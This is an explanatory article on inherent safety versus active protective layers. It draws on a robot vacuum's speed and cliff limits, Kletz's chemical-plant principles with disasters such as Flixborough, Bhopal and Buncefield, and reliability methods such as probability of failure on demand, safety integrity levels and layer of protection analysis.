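# Inherent safety through physical limits versus active protective layers

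## Removing a hazard and guarding against it

Designers can make a dangerous machine safer by removing the danger, for instance by building the machine lighter, slower or weaker. This is inherent safety, and nothing has to work correctly for the harm to stay small. Designers can also leave the danger in and add an active layer of sensors and reflexes, which has to detect the danger, decide what to do and stop the machine. A robot vacuum cleaner relies on inherent safety when it bumps into an ankle and on an active layer when it reaches the top of a staircase.

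The Create 3 is a convenient example. It is a Roomba i3 without the brushes and suction, which iRobot sells to schools and developers. The shop listing, iRobot's *create 3 educational robot*, gives a weight of 4.68 kg, probably an upper bound, since the dimensions next to it look like those of the box. iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* gives the normal top speed as 0.306 metres per second, less than a quarter of walking pace. At that weight and speed, the robot would hit an ankle with about 0.22 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²), roughly what a one-kilogram bag of sugar has after falling two centimetres. The robot backs away when its bumper senses contact, but the ankle's safety doesn't depend on this. With a broken bumper, the robot would keep pushing until its wheels slipped, which would be a nuisance but unlikely to injure anyone.

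A 4.68 kg object falling down a flight of stairs 2.5 metres high releases about 115 joules, some 500 times the energy of the bump. The energy comes from the height of the stairs, so a slower motor would not reduce it. Four infrared cliff sensors on the robot's underside monitor the floor to keep it from falling. When they detect an edge, a reflex overrides the user's command and drives the robot away. iRobot's *Reflexes* lists this among the behaviours that are on by default and that the user can switch off.

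The speed cap of 0.306 m/s also helps keep the robot from falling down stairs. iRobot lists the robot's "true maximum" as 0.460 m/s and warns that above the default speed of 0.306 m/s it may not stop in time at a cliff. Braking distance is v²/2a, where a is the deceleration, so it grows with the square of the speed. If the robot braked at 0.9 m/s², the highest acceleration that its wheel commands allow, it would need about 5 cm to stop from the default speed and about 12 cm from the true maximum.

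The cliff sensors also cannot detect an edge behind the robot, because all four are at the front. iRobot's engineers therefore let the robot reverse only briefly, and only after it has driven forward over ground without an edge. If someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, the limit on reversing triggers at once, because the robot has not yet explored the ground there. If a user switches this limit off, the robot will reverse down stairs.

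### Hazard, harm and risk

The draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025). The definitions in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), are nearly the same.

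Some hazards are always present, such as a moving blade or a hot surface, and others appear without warning, as when a part breaks and flies off. The drop at the top of the stairs is always present, even while the robot sits on its charger and the risk of a fall is almost zero.

The two methods of protection reduce different parts of the risk. A lighter robot reduces severity because it does less damage in every collision. Cliff sensors make a fall less likely but no less severe, since the robot falls just as far if they fail. Some active layers do reduce severity. The Create 3, for example, has a reflex that slows it down when its infrared sensors detect an obstacle close by, so that it hits more gently. But this protection depends on the reflex working, whereas low mass limits the damage even when the sensors or software fail.

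ISO 12100 covers only harm to people, though ISO notes that the same method of assessment works for damage to animals, property and the environment. In this broader sense, a login credential that lets its holder delete a company's data is a hazard, just as a tank of toxic liquid is.

### Four classes of protection

Chemical engineers divide protection more finely, into inherent, passive, active and procedural measures. Sandia National Laboratories (2012), an American government laboratory, taught the scheme in a course in Indonesia, with an example of each:

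- Inherent: the plant uses water as a solvent in place of a flammable liquid.
- Passive: the designers specify a robust pressure vessel or a blast-resistant building, which reduces the risk without any device having to function.
- Active: a level switch shuts off the pump when the tank is 90% full.
- Procedural: people follow rules, such as a permit system for welding and other hot work, or an emergency plan.

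Sandia's slides mark the inherent end of this list as generally more reliable. The preference goes back to the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who argued for avoiding hazards rather than controlling them with added equipment.

A household can apply all four to its robot vacuum. A flat on one floor provides inherent safety because it has no stairs for the robot to fall down. Where there are stairs, a stair gate is a passive safeguard, the robot's cliff sensors are an active layer, and shutting the door before starting the robot is a procedure, which fails if the owner forgets. Product names are a poor guide to the class. iRobot's "virtual wall" marks off part of a room, but it is an active layer because the robot has to detect it and turn away. Unlike a gate, it will not stop a robot whose sensors have failed.

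The classes overlap, as Sandia National Laboratories acknowledges. Keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site, for example, can involve both inherent safety and administrative control. If the plant keeps less of it in the same tank, someone has to make sure the level stays low, and Sandia's slides mark storing less material as a measure that requires administrative control. A smaller tank physically limits the quantity without relying on anyone's discipline, provided no one installs a second tank.

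### The order that machine-safety rules prescribe

For machines, ISO 12100 (current edition 2010) prescribes three steps in order: inherently safe design, then safeguards, then information for the user, including warnings. IDEC, a maker of industrial components, gives reducing driving energy, lowering circuit voltage and using harmless substances as examples of the first step, and points out that only this step can eliminate a hazard completely.

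The order is based on experience. In a 2003 edition, since superseded, ISO wrote that measures inherent to the machine are likely to remain effective, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated". Violation matters because even a guard that works perfectly gives no protection once a worker has unscrewed it to reach a jam.

European law contains the same order. Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation a manufacturer must apply these principles "in the order given":

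1. Eliminate hazards or, where that is not possible, minimise risks, through inherently safe design and construction.
2. Take the necessary protective measures against risks that the manufacturer cannot eliminate.
3. Inform users of the risks that remain, and of any training or protective equipment they need.

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act do not postpone that date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French news summary. Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force, and OSHwiki, an encyclopedia of occupational safety, gives the same three steps for it. The principle also fits the robot vacuum, although the EU leaves household appliances to other legislation.

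The order rules out going straight to a sensor or a warning label when a smaller motor would have been enough. It does not require every machine to be harmless. A saw needs a sharp blade, and a press too weak to crush a finger could probably not press a car door either. ISO's definition of safeguarding allows for this by covering hazards that designers "cannot reasonably" eliminate, though "reasonably" leaves a lot of room for argument. The European Union also requires that emergency stops back up other safeguards and never replace them.

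ISO's three steps do not exactly match the chemical engineers' four classes. The second step covers both guards, which are physical barriers, and protective devices, which include equipment that detects people. A fence therefore belongs to the same step as a light beam that stops the machine when someone interrupts the beam, although the fence needs no sensing and the light beam needs a working sensor, controller and brake.

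### Inherently safe against a named hazard

Calling a machine "inherently safe" without qualification makes no sense. Sandia National Laboratories allows even the weaker phrase "inherently safer" only in a comparison with another technology that states the hazard, its location and the people it might affect. A change that reduces one hazard can easily increase another. If a plant replaces one large gas cylinder with many small ones, a single leak releases less gas, but workers have to connect and disconnect cylinders far more often, which creates more chances for a leak.

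A claim of inherent safety can be narrow. The vacuum cleaner is inherently safe with regard to collisions with ankles, but not with regard to stairs or a person tripping over it in the dark. Its low mass and low speed also do not reduce the danger of a battery fire. Its lithium-ion battery has a capacity of 1,800 milliamp-hours at a nominal 14.4 volts, or about 93,000 joules, which is more than 400,000 times the energy of the robot's motion at its default speed.

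A smaller hazard does not always mean a smaller risk. In an exercise from Sandia's course, students compare crossing a country by land with crossing it by airliner. The airliner flies at 970 km/h and an altitude of 10.3 km with full fuel tanks, and by any measure of stored energy it is the more hazardous vehicle. Most people who know the accident figures would still call it the lower risk. Aviation achieves this through many layers of protection, at great expense, which shows that inherent safety is not the same thing as safety.

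### Physical limits and software-enforced limits

A physical limit is a ceiling on mass, speed, force, energy or stock that the hardware imposes whatever the software commands. A small motor, a low gear and a small tank all impose one. Software can also enforce a ceiling, and the two may look identical on a data sheet, where "maximum speed 0.3 m/s" could describe either. They can be distinguished by asking what the machine would do if the software issued the worst command it could.

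If the Create 3's "true maximum" speed of 0.460 m/s is set by its motors and gears, its bumps are harmless whatever software it runs. At that speed it carries about 0.5 joules, the energy of a one-kilogram bag of sugar after a fall of five centimetres. The cap of 0.306 m/s depends on software, and a user can lift it by setting one parameter, `safety_override`, to `full`. iRobot offers this openly for "more adventurous users", and the robot turns its safety features back on while it runs one of its built-in autonomous behaviours. That seems a sensible product decision, but it means the cliff protection depends on a speed limit that users can remove, whereas no setting can change the robot's low mass.

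A limit enforced by software is therefore an active layer, even when the manufacturer presents it as a feature of the design. The system must measure the speed or count the commands, compare the result with the limit, and act on the motors, and any of these steps can fail. A manual on ManualsLib for the LD platform, a wheeled mobile robot, describes a safety system that normally brings the platform to a controlled stop if it exceeds a limit on reverse speed. But if somebody has pressed the emergency stop and then overridden the brake release, the safety system cannot stop the platform if it starts to roll, because the motors have no power.

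A speed cap is simpler than a cliff sensor because it only has to track the robot's own wheels, not recognise a staircase or a child. It probably fails less often, but engineers still have to estimate the probability that it will fail. Some manufacturers do not vouch for their software at all. Clearpath Robotics, which makes unmanned ground vehicles, states in *Safety* that it guarantees no level of safety for its software or for hardware without a safety rating.

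ISO has been somewhat undecided about where such limits belong. The current ISO 12100, in Standards Malaysia's edition, *MS ISO 12100:2012* (2012), has a clause on control systems in its chapter on inherently safe design. The first draft of ISO's revision, *Safety of machinery* (2025), moves the requirements for control systems to the chapter on safeguarding. It also counts any "limiting device", including one that limits speed, as a protective device, and inherently safe design by definition does without protective devices. This is close to the distinction drawn above, but the draft still lets designers achieve inherent safety by changing a machine's "operating characteristics", and a manufacturer could argue that lowering the programmed speed does this. ISO has not yet published the revision; the catalogue entry gives April 2027.

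The separation is clearer for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), their current safety standard, has separate clauses for mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based ways of limiting a robot's motion, and it classes the monitoring of speed limits as a safety function, meaning one that has to work. The European Union lists "software ensuring safety functions" as a safety component, alongside emergency stops and roll-over bars. It also prohibits operators from changing a control system's settings where this could lead to a hazardous situation. A machine covered by that rule probably could not come with the Create 3's override, so its speed cap would be harder to lift, although software would still enforce it.

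Designers of chemical plants, robot arms, humanoids, delivery robots and reactors have to decide when to remove a hazard and when they can leave it in and rely on a protective layer that must detect danger. The same choice is less familiar in capable software, which has no mass or speed to reduce. This raises the questions of what removing the hazard would mean for such a system and how long the limit would hold.

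## Kletz's principles of inherent safety in chemical plants

In the chemical industry, systematic study of whether to remove hazards or guard against them began only after a disaster. In June 1974 a vapour cloud exploded at a plant in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, England, and killed 28 people. The plant made intermediates for nylon by oxidising hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, with air in six large reactors in a row. When the fifth reactor began to leak, the staff removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. Victor Edwards (2014) writes in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* that the only record of this change was a chalk drawing on the workshop floor. The bellows in the pipe failed and about 40 tons of cyclohexane vapour escaped. The explosion happened on a Saturday and would have killed many more people on a working day.

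### Why the Flixborough release was so large

Poor engineering of the pipe caused the leak, but earlier design decisions determined how much could escape. The reactors converted only 6% of the cyclohexane on each pass, so the plant had to put roughly 17 tonnes through them for every tonne that reacted and recycle the other 16. This recycling made the process inefficient as well as dangerous. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, a review from the early 1990s, Trevor Kletz wrote that such recycled material gets a series of "free rides".

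The cyclohexane was also at 155 °C and 10 atmospheres. At normal pressure it boils at 81 °C, so what escaped was 74 degrees above its boiling point and part of it vaporised at once. That fraction is roughly c(T − T_b)/L, where c is the liquid's specific heat, T − T_b the excess temperature and L the heat needed to vaporise a kilogram. With c at about 2.1 kJ per kilogram per degree and L at 360 kJ per kilogram, the fraction is about 43%, and much of the rest would have become spray. The same quantity spilled cold would have been a serious fire risk, but it would have evaporated far more slowly. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, list the size of the stock, its temperature and a control room too close to the plant among the things that made the consequences so severe.

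Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, drew the general lesson in a December 1977 lecture, which he published the following May as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable and toxic material, or such high temperatures and pressures. Designers had usually accepted whatever stock the process required and then added equipment to control it. Kletz suggested only that designers of new plants "make a low inventory one of our aims", and he rejected any ban on large stocks. Dennis Hendershot reprints the passage in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

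The principles that grew out of the lecture, and their names, have varied over the years. Kletz's own terms were intensification, substitution, attenuation, simplification and limitation of effects. The American Center for Chemical Process Safety uses the plainer words minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

### Intensification and Bhopal

Intensification means using so little of a hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it leaks. The strongest case for it is the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, where a pesticide plant kept a large stock of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic intermediate. Water got into one of the tanks and reacted with the MIC, which heated up, boiled and escaped through the relief valve. A scrubber should have washed the vapour out or a flare should have burned it, but the scrubber was not running and workers had removed a corroded section of the pipe to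 the flare. At least 3,000 people died.

The plant was shut down at the time, so it had no immediate use for the MIC. Kletz put MIC among the materials that are "convenient but not essential to store". A stock of intermediate lets one half of a plant keep working while the other half is down for repairs, but the plant can make the same product without that stock.

One American manufacturer did away with its stock of MIC within six months of the Bhopal disaster. Its plant had been receiving MIC in railway tank cars from another plant 1,200 miles away. The company installed a process that made MIC on site and immediately reacted it to form the finished pesticide. According to Victor Edwards, the new process never contains more than a few pounds of MIC. No more than that could escape, even if every protective device failed at once.

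Other companies kept storing MIC. In August 2008 a vessel burst at an insecticide plant in West Virginia, killing two people and starting a fire near a tank of MIC. The tank survived, which Murphy and Ackroyd credit to "inherent safety considerations", meaning a shield against flying debris and water cannons to keep the tank cool. But the shield is a passive safeguard, the water cannons have to be turned on, and neither removed the MIC.

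Reactors offer the most room for intensification, because many reactions are slow and need a large volume. A long thin tube can sometimes replace a pot reactor, and if the tube breaks, its bore limits how fast the contents can escape. Kletz cites a calculation that a tube 5 cm across could in theory carry 20,000 tonnes a year, and a 1 cm tube 1,000 tonnes, with the liquid moving at only around half a metre per second. Friction in the tube often rules this out, although brewers have pushed something resembling "thick porridge" through tubes 90 metres long.

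### Substitution

Substitution replaces a hazardous material or reaction with a safer one. Manufacturers once made acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics, from acetylene and hydrogen cyanide. Both can explode, and hydrogen cyanide is also very toxic. A later process starts from propylene, ammonia and oxygen. It is less hazardous, but propylene is still flammable.

Sometimes the substitute makes an accident impossible. Helium producers purify the gas by passing it over carbon cooled to −196 °C. If the helium contains too much oxygen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel is less efficient, but it cannot burn. In another of Kletz's examples, some waterworks add sulphuric acid to drinking water to adjust its acidity. If they use carbon dioxide instead, a faulty dosing pump cannot overdose the water, because the excess gas does not dissolve.

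### Attenuation

A plant that cannot do without a hazardous material can often keep it in a less dangerous form. At 21 °C pure ammonia has a vapour pressure of 8.8 atmospheres, so it has to be kept in a pressure vessel, and if the vessel breaks, the ammonia rapidly forms a toxic cloud. A 19% solution of ammonia in water has a vapour pressure well below one atmosphere, so a spill gives off fumes but does not boil. Alfred Nobel did something similar in 1867 when he made dynamite by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert solid.

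Cooling also works because it lowers vapour pressure. Cold chlorine, for example, produces a much smaller cloud when it leaks. However, the refrigeration unit has to keep running, whereas diluted ammonia stays diluted during a power cut.

### Simplification

Every additional valve, pump or instrument can leak, break or be operated wrongly. Simplification removes the equipment or the opportunity for error. Kelly Keim and Scott Ostrowski, ExxonMobil engineers, give an example in Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* (2015). A plant had a silo holding up to 80,000 pounds of aluminium chloride, a powder that reacts violently with water and gives off toxic hydrogen chloride. Gas leaving the silo passed through a tower in which trickling water washed out the dust. If the tower's drain blocked, the water would rise and eventually run back into the silo.

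The engineers put an open funnel in the water supply, well below the height at which water could enter the silo. If the drain blocks, the water now spills over the top of the funnel onto the ground. The usual remedy would have been an active layer of level sensors, alarms and an automatic trip to shut off the water. The funnel cost far less than the sensors, and no one has to test it for hidden electrical faults.

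The same article describes a 2,300-volt switch cabinet on which workers were supposed to hang a padlock before repairing a pump. The lock belonged on a tab above the switch, but people kept putting it through a more obvious loop on the door handle, where it did not stop anyone from turning the power back on. Training and two signs did not help, and eventually someone sawed off the loop.

### Limitation of effects

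Designers can also limit the damage a failure does by restricting the energy available to it. If a distillation column is heated with steam that is not hot enough to overpressure it, the column stays within its limits even when its cooling fails. This needs no thermostat, because steam cannot heat the column above the steam's own temperature.

A runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida killed four people in 2007. The vessel normally ran at 50 psi and was rated to 600, but its rupture disc, a thin plate designed to burst and release pressure, was set to open only at 400. In later tests the pressure rose by about 2,200 bar per minute, fast enough to go from 400 to 600 psi in under half a second. The disc opened too late, and the vessel exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. Murphy and Ackroyd point out that the vessel would have released less energy if it had vented, or even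 failed, at a lower pressure.

Chemical Processing also reports how one such limit failed. Aluminium chloride often clogged a pipe leading into a reactor, and operators blew it clear with nitrogen at 140 psi. If they left the wrong valve open, the nitrogen could burst a disc on the vessel above and scatter the powder over several acres. The engineers therefore reduced the nitrogen supply within reach of a hose to 75 psi, which was too weak to burst the disc, and added a relief valve so that no one could turn the pressure up. But 140-psi nitrogen was still available elsewhere on the site, and after several hours of trying to clear a clog, one operator tied two hoses together to reach it.

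Distance also limits effects, protecting people without making an explosion smaller. David Edwards (2022), in *Words from the Wise*, quotes Kletz's maxim for this, "People who are not there cannot be killed". One refinery moved its control building and offices away from the plant and bought the surrounding land as a buffer.

Passive safeguards can also fail. Kletz points out that fire insulation can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Passive designs can still achieve a lot, as in nuclear reactors. Radioactive decay keeps producing heat after a shutdown, usually about 6% of full power, and most water-cooled reactors need pumps to carry it away. At Three Mile Island, the American plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, the core was only slightly lower than the steam generators, and loops in the pipes trapped steam, so the water could not circulate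 by convection. Later designs with a better layout can remove 25% of full power by convection alone. These reactors still produce decay heat, but a pump failure no longer makes them overheat.

### Intrinsically safe circuits

Electrical engineers already had a version of this idea for instruments used where flammable gas may be present. A spark ignites gas only if it carries enough energy. For the most easily ignited mixtures with air, the threshold is about 0.3 millijoules for methane and 0.02 millijoules for hydrogen. An intrinsically safe circuit limits its voltage, its current, and the energy stored in its capacitors and coils (½CV² and ½LI²), so that its sparks stay below the threshold even if someone cuts the cable. This leaves little margin with hydrogen, because at 24 volts a capacitor of only 0.07 microfarads holds 0.02 millijoules.

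The international standard for these circuits, IEC 60079-11, specifies how many faults they must tolerate. A level "ia" circuit remains safe with two component faults, a level "ib" circuit with one, and a level "ic" circuit only in normal operation. To meet level "ia", a designer might fit three voltage-limiting diodes in parallel, so that one still works after two have failed.

Intrinsically safe circuits are probably the purest form of inherent safety in industry, because they carry too little energy to ignite gas. A gas detector that cuts the power has to detect the gas first, and a heavy enclosure contains an explosion but doesn't prevent it. However, an intrinsically safe circuit usually draws its power from a supply that could ignite gas, so its safety depends on the components between them to limit the energy. This is why the standard specifies how many faults the circuit must withstand.

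Kletz first called his approach "intrinsically safer", and according to CEP the word became "inherently" to avoid confusion with the electrical term for these circuits.

### Moving the risk elsewhere

Reducing a hazard in one place can increase it in another. Many waterworks have replaced chlorine gas with bleach, which is much safer for their neighbours, but four consultants from the AcuTech Group note in CEP (2023) that the factory making the bleach may then need more chlorine. Bleach can also require more lorry journeys, as can diluted ammonia. A plant using a 19% ammonia solution has to take delivery of more than five kilograms of solution for each kilogram of ammonia. Smaller tanks and gas cylinders also have to be connected more often.

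The usual reply is to count the hazard along the whole supply chain, which is sensible but hard for a company that controls only one end of it. Making a chemical on site and using it at once avoids the problem by removing both the stock and the transport. Yet the same consultants list buying a hazardous intermediate instead of making it as a way to minimise the hazard. The American MIC plant made its own intermediate instead. Buying takes a dangerous process off the company's site, but the process continues at the supplier's, and the intermediate then has to be transported.

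### Trade-offs and the difficulty of scoring

Stainless steel pipes corrode more slowly than carbon steel ones, and CEP recommends stainless steel as a substitute that can nearly eliminate corrosion. But if chlorides are present, stainless steel can crack under stress, and the cracks are difficult to find before the pipe breaks. Keim and Ostrowski conclude in Chemical Processing that carbon steel, with regular inspection and replacement, may be the inherently safer choice. They are probably right that it is sometimes safer, but its advantage is that it fails slowly and visibly enough for inspection to work, so its safety still relies on a procedure.

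Pumps involve a similar trade-off. A pump without seals cannot leak through them, but it overheats quickly if it runs dry and may need additional protection. Kletz accepted such trade-offs and argued for inherently safer designs on balance.

Engineers would like a score to help them strike that balance. Several indices exist, including the Dow Fire & Explosion Index and the Mond Index. *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, a study by Mansfield and Cassidy sponsored by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in the early 1990s, proposed a "plant friendliness index". It would combine the properties of the materials, the quantities, the storage conditions, and the complexity of the process and its controls. Anyone who adds these up has to decide how many tonnes of flammable solvent are as bad as a kilogram of toxic gas, and no measurement can settle that. The study also suggested a cruder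 way to compare chemical routes, which is to mark each alternative as better than, equal to or worse than the original. Doing this separately for each hazard would at least keep the trade-offs visible.

### Slow adoption

Companies did not rush to build inherently safer plants, even though these are often cheaper as well. Kletz examined Higee, a compact rotating machine that can replace a tall distillation column and halve the cost of the equipment. It worked, but very few companies used it. Managers distrusted rotating machinery, although Higee turns no faster than an ordinary centrifuge. Distillation equipment also made up little of a project's cost, so the manager of any one project would save little and might have to explain a delay. The company as a whole would have gained from trying one, but many companies had reorganised into separate businesses and no longer had a central department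 to pay for it.

Mansfield and Cassidy's team found a more general reason when they interviewed chemical and nuclear companies. Mainly safety specialists knew about inherent safety, while the chemists and designers who could have applied it did not. Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which a team works through the plant's drawings looking for possible deviations, had spread much further. The team suspected this was because a HAZOP is an activity that managers can schedule and budget for, whereas inherent safety was only an idea. A HAZOP also tends to come late. By the time engineers have drawn the first outline of the process, they may have committed up to 80% of the plant's cost, and they are unlikely to start again with different chemistry.

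### American rules in 2026

Regulation could force companies to consider alternatives early. Contra Costa County in California and the state of New Jersey already require reviews of inherently safer design for certain hazardous substances. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its position several times. In 1996 it declined to require these reviews, reasoning that companies' hazard-review teams regularly suggested safer alternatives anyway. That is hard to reconcile with Mansfield and Cassidy's interview findings, though they studied different companies.

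The EPA introduced a requirement for an analysis of safer technology and alternatives in 2017, repealed it in 2019 before it took effect, and restored it in 2024 as part of its revised risk management rule. Companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and on 24 February 2026 it published a proposal to cut it back. Existing processes in the oil, coal and chemical industries would no longer need the analysis, which would apply only to processes that newly enter Program 3, the strictest tier of the rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. In its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*, EPA seeks to remove burdens where "there is not specific data available" to show that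 the rule reduces accidental releases.

The EPA's main evidence is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The federal requirement was never in force during those years, so accidents can fall without it, but the figures do not show whether they would have fallen further with it. A count of accidents also gives a small leak the same weight as a disaster like Flixborough. Earthjustice, a legal group that opposes the change, reports in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that covered plants have had more than 2,800 incidents since 2004, killing 113 people. Those figures also do not show how many of the incidents or deaths a review of alternatives would have prevented.

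Keim and Ostrowski doubted in 2015 that a mandate would achieve much, comparing it to putting up signs that read "Be Safe". They work for a company that would have to comply, which may bias them, but a review done only to satisfy an inspector may well change nothing. In late September 2026, Earthjustice still described the rollback of the 2024 requirement as a proposal. Unless the EPA makes the rollback final first, the requirement will take effect in May 2027.

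## How active protective layers work and fail

A fuel depot exists to store petrol, so it cannot follow Kletz's advice to get rid of its stock and needs protective layers to keep the petrol in the tanks. Two of these layers failed on the same night in December 2005 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (Process Engineering, 2006) reported that a pipeline began filling Tank 912 at around 7 pm, at 550 cubic metres an hour. At about 3 am the level gauge reading stopped changing, although petrol was still flowing in. The tank should have been full by 5.20 am, but the pumping continued, and the overflow led to massive explosions and a fire.

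The tank also had an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report, the switch was inoperable, so nothing could alert the control room. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but the padlock was missing. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* attributes this to the supplier, who had not explained the padlock's importance to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the depot. The gauge had been sticking on and off since August, and nobody had dealt with the problem effectively.

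### From the sensor to the safe state

A trip is a system that shuts a process down automatically. *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides it into sensors, a logic solver and final elements, which are usually valves, motors or circuit breakers. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a tank whose filling is regulated by an ordinary control system. A separate trip, with its own level transmitter, logic and shutdown valve, takes over if the level rises too far.

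The transmitter has to measure the level correctly, but it can stick, drift or lose its signal. The logic solver then compares the reading with a limit. Its program may contain an error, an engineer may have entered the wrong limit, or a technician may have bypassed the trip during maintenance and forgotten to restore it.

If the level is too high, the logic solver signals a small pilot valve, which makes the main valve close. Valves are often the weakest part. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, estimate that in 45% of dangerous failures in shutdown valves on oil and gas facilities, the valve fails to close. In another 40% it closes too slowly, and in the remaining 15% it leaks once closed.

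NTNU defines a safe state as one in which the undesired event cannot occur, and the system has to reach it in time. Here, the safe state is a closed inlet and a level that has stopped rising. At Buncefield's filling rate, a valve that took a minute to close would let in up to nine more cubic metres, so the trip has to act while the tank still has room for them. Designers often use a spring to close the valve, so that a loss of power also leads to the safe state. Losing power does not make every machine safe, since a humanoid robot, for example, may fall on someone.

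### Probability of failure on demand

A trip may go years without being needed, and a stuck valve looks the same as a working one until it has to close. Engineers call such a fault a dangerous undetected failure. Some equipment can detect some of its own faults, but to find the rest, plant staff have to do a proof test, in which they deliberately operate the trip to see whether it works.

Suppose these hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and engineers test the equipment every τ hours and repair any fault they find. Right after a test the probability of a hidden fault is close to zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to about λτ just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

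PFDavg ≈ λτ/2

The average probability of failure on demand, PFDavg, is approximately λτ/2, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. The approximation holds when λτ is small and the test finds every fault. For shutdown valves, Ottermo and colleagues put λ at 2.3 failures per million hours. With one test a year (every 8,760 hours), PFDavg is 0.010, so a valve would fail on about 1 demand in 100. Testing twice a year would halve this.

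A plant learns little about such rates from its own tests. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two hidden failures per million hours would pass an average of about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A plant with 25 such components should expect to find a fault about every two years.

A trip fails if its sensors, its logic or its valves fail, so engineers add the three probabilities. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a trip that protects against high pressure. It has three pressure transmitters, two of which must agree, duplicated logic, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. The probability of failure on demand is 0.000236 for the sensors, 0.0000019 for the logic and 0.00105 for the valves. The total is 0.00129, or one failure in 777 demands. The valves account for about four-fifths of that total, and the logic contributes so little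 that making it more reliable would make almost no difference.

Multiplying this probability by the frequency of demands gives the frequency of accidents, at least when demands are brief. NTNU's notes also cover a fire pump, which has to start and then keep running. The pump fails to start in 2% of fires, and the chance of a breakdown during a three-hour fire adds 3%. If there is a fire every 20 years, a fire will burn without a working pump about once every 400 years.

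### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). NTNU and the 61508 Association give these ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
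| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The second and third columns apply when demands come no more than once a year. When demands are more frequent, a yearly test offers little protection, because a demand will probably reveal the fault before the test does. The standard then limits dangerous failures per hour, shown in the last column.

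Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range of risk reduction. The 61508 Association's pressure trip has a risk reduction factor of 777, but this falls to 295 after corrections for shared failures and for faults that the tests miss. These corrections more than double the trip's calculated probability of failure, yet it remains in SIL 2.

To earn a safety integrity level under IEC 61508, a system needs a low enough calculated probability of failure and must also meet requirements on its software, design process and amount of redundancy. The standard adds these requirements because the calculation covers random hardware failures but not systematic ones, such as programming errors, which recur whenever the same conditions do.

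### Layer of protection analysis and shared failures

Companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how many layers they need and how reliable each should be. The American Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) describes it as a simplified method that works in orders of magnitude. Analysts choose an accident scenario, estimate how often the event that starts it occurs, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails. If the resulting accident frequency is too high, they add a layer. After Buncefield, a task group of British companies and regulators suggested LOPA as a more consistent way to set the integrity level of overfill protection, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

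Suppose filling a tank goes wrong once in ten years, and two layers can each prevent an overflow but fail 1 time in 100. The frequency of overflows is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 a year, or once in 100,000 years. Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* points out that this multiplication is valid only if all the events are independent.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a common cause that disables both. The probability of this shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The other 95% are still independent, so the probability that both layers fail independently is 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, or about 6 overflows in 100,000 years at one demand every ten years. The shared cause accounts for 85% of them. A third layer of the same kind, vulnerable to the same cause, would reduce the figure only to about 5 in 100,000 years.

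Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated it from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an earlier handbook. With their 12% for shutdown valves, the overflow frequency in the example rises to about 13 in 100,000.

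These values involve considerable judgement. Three ways of calculating the factor for shutdown valves gave 10%, 16% and 24%, and individual installations ranged from 5% to 40%. Ottermo and colleagues, who draw on the same field study, settled on 8% for a similar group of valves. All of these figures are well above the zero assumed in simple multiplication.

The causes were often mundane. Eleven valves failed to close because someone had installed fail-open valves where fail-closed ones were needed. Nineteen closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections, and six because temperature changes had altered the viscosity of the hydraulic oil. On one facility, six fire dampers in the same air inlet failed a test together, and the same six failed again two years later, but nobody had established the cause.

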